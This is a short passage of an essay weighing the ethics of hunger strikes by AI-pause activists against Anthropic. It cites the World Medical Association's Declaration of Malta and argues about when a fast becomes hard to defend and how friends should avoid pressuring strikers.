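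Her friends have stricter duties than she does, and should not praise her for each extra day or let her believe the company is about to give in. The Declaration of Malta, the World Medical Association's guidance on hunger strikes, tells doctors to speak to strikers in private and make sure nobody is pressing them to continue. It also says doctors should not force-feed a competent person who has freely refused food. A pause group could adopt the first rule by finding an independent doctor before a fast begins and promising that anyone who stops early will be as welcome as before.

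All three men were entitled to fast. The London strike was wiser than Reichstadter's, because it had an achievable demand and both men stopped while the danger was still fairly low. Reichstadter's first week or two are also easy to defend. His fourth week is much harder to defend, because Amodei had shown no sign of responding. Reichstadter was right to stop when his body began to fail. If it emerged that Anthropic was seriously considering a meeting and that Reichstadter knew this, his last weeks would be defensible. If fellow activists pushed any of the strikers to continue, they would deserve criticism for risking someone else's life.
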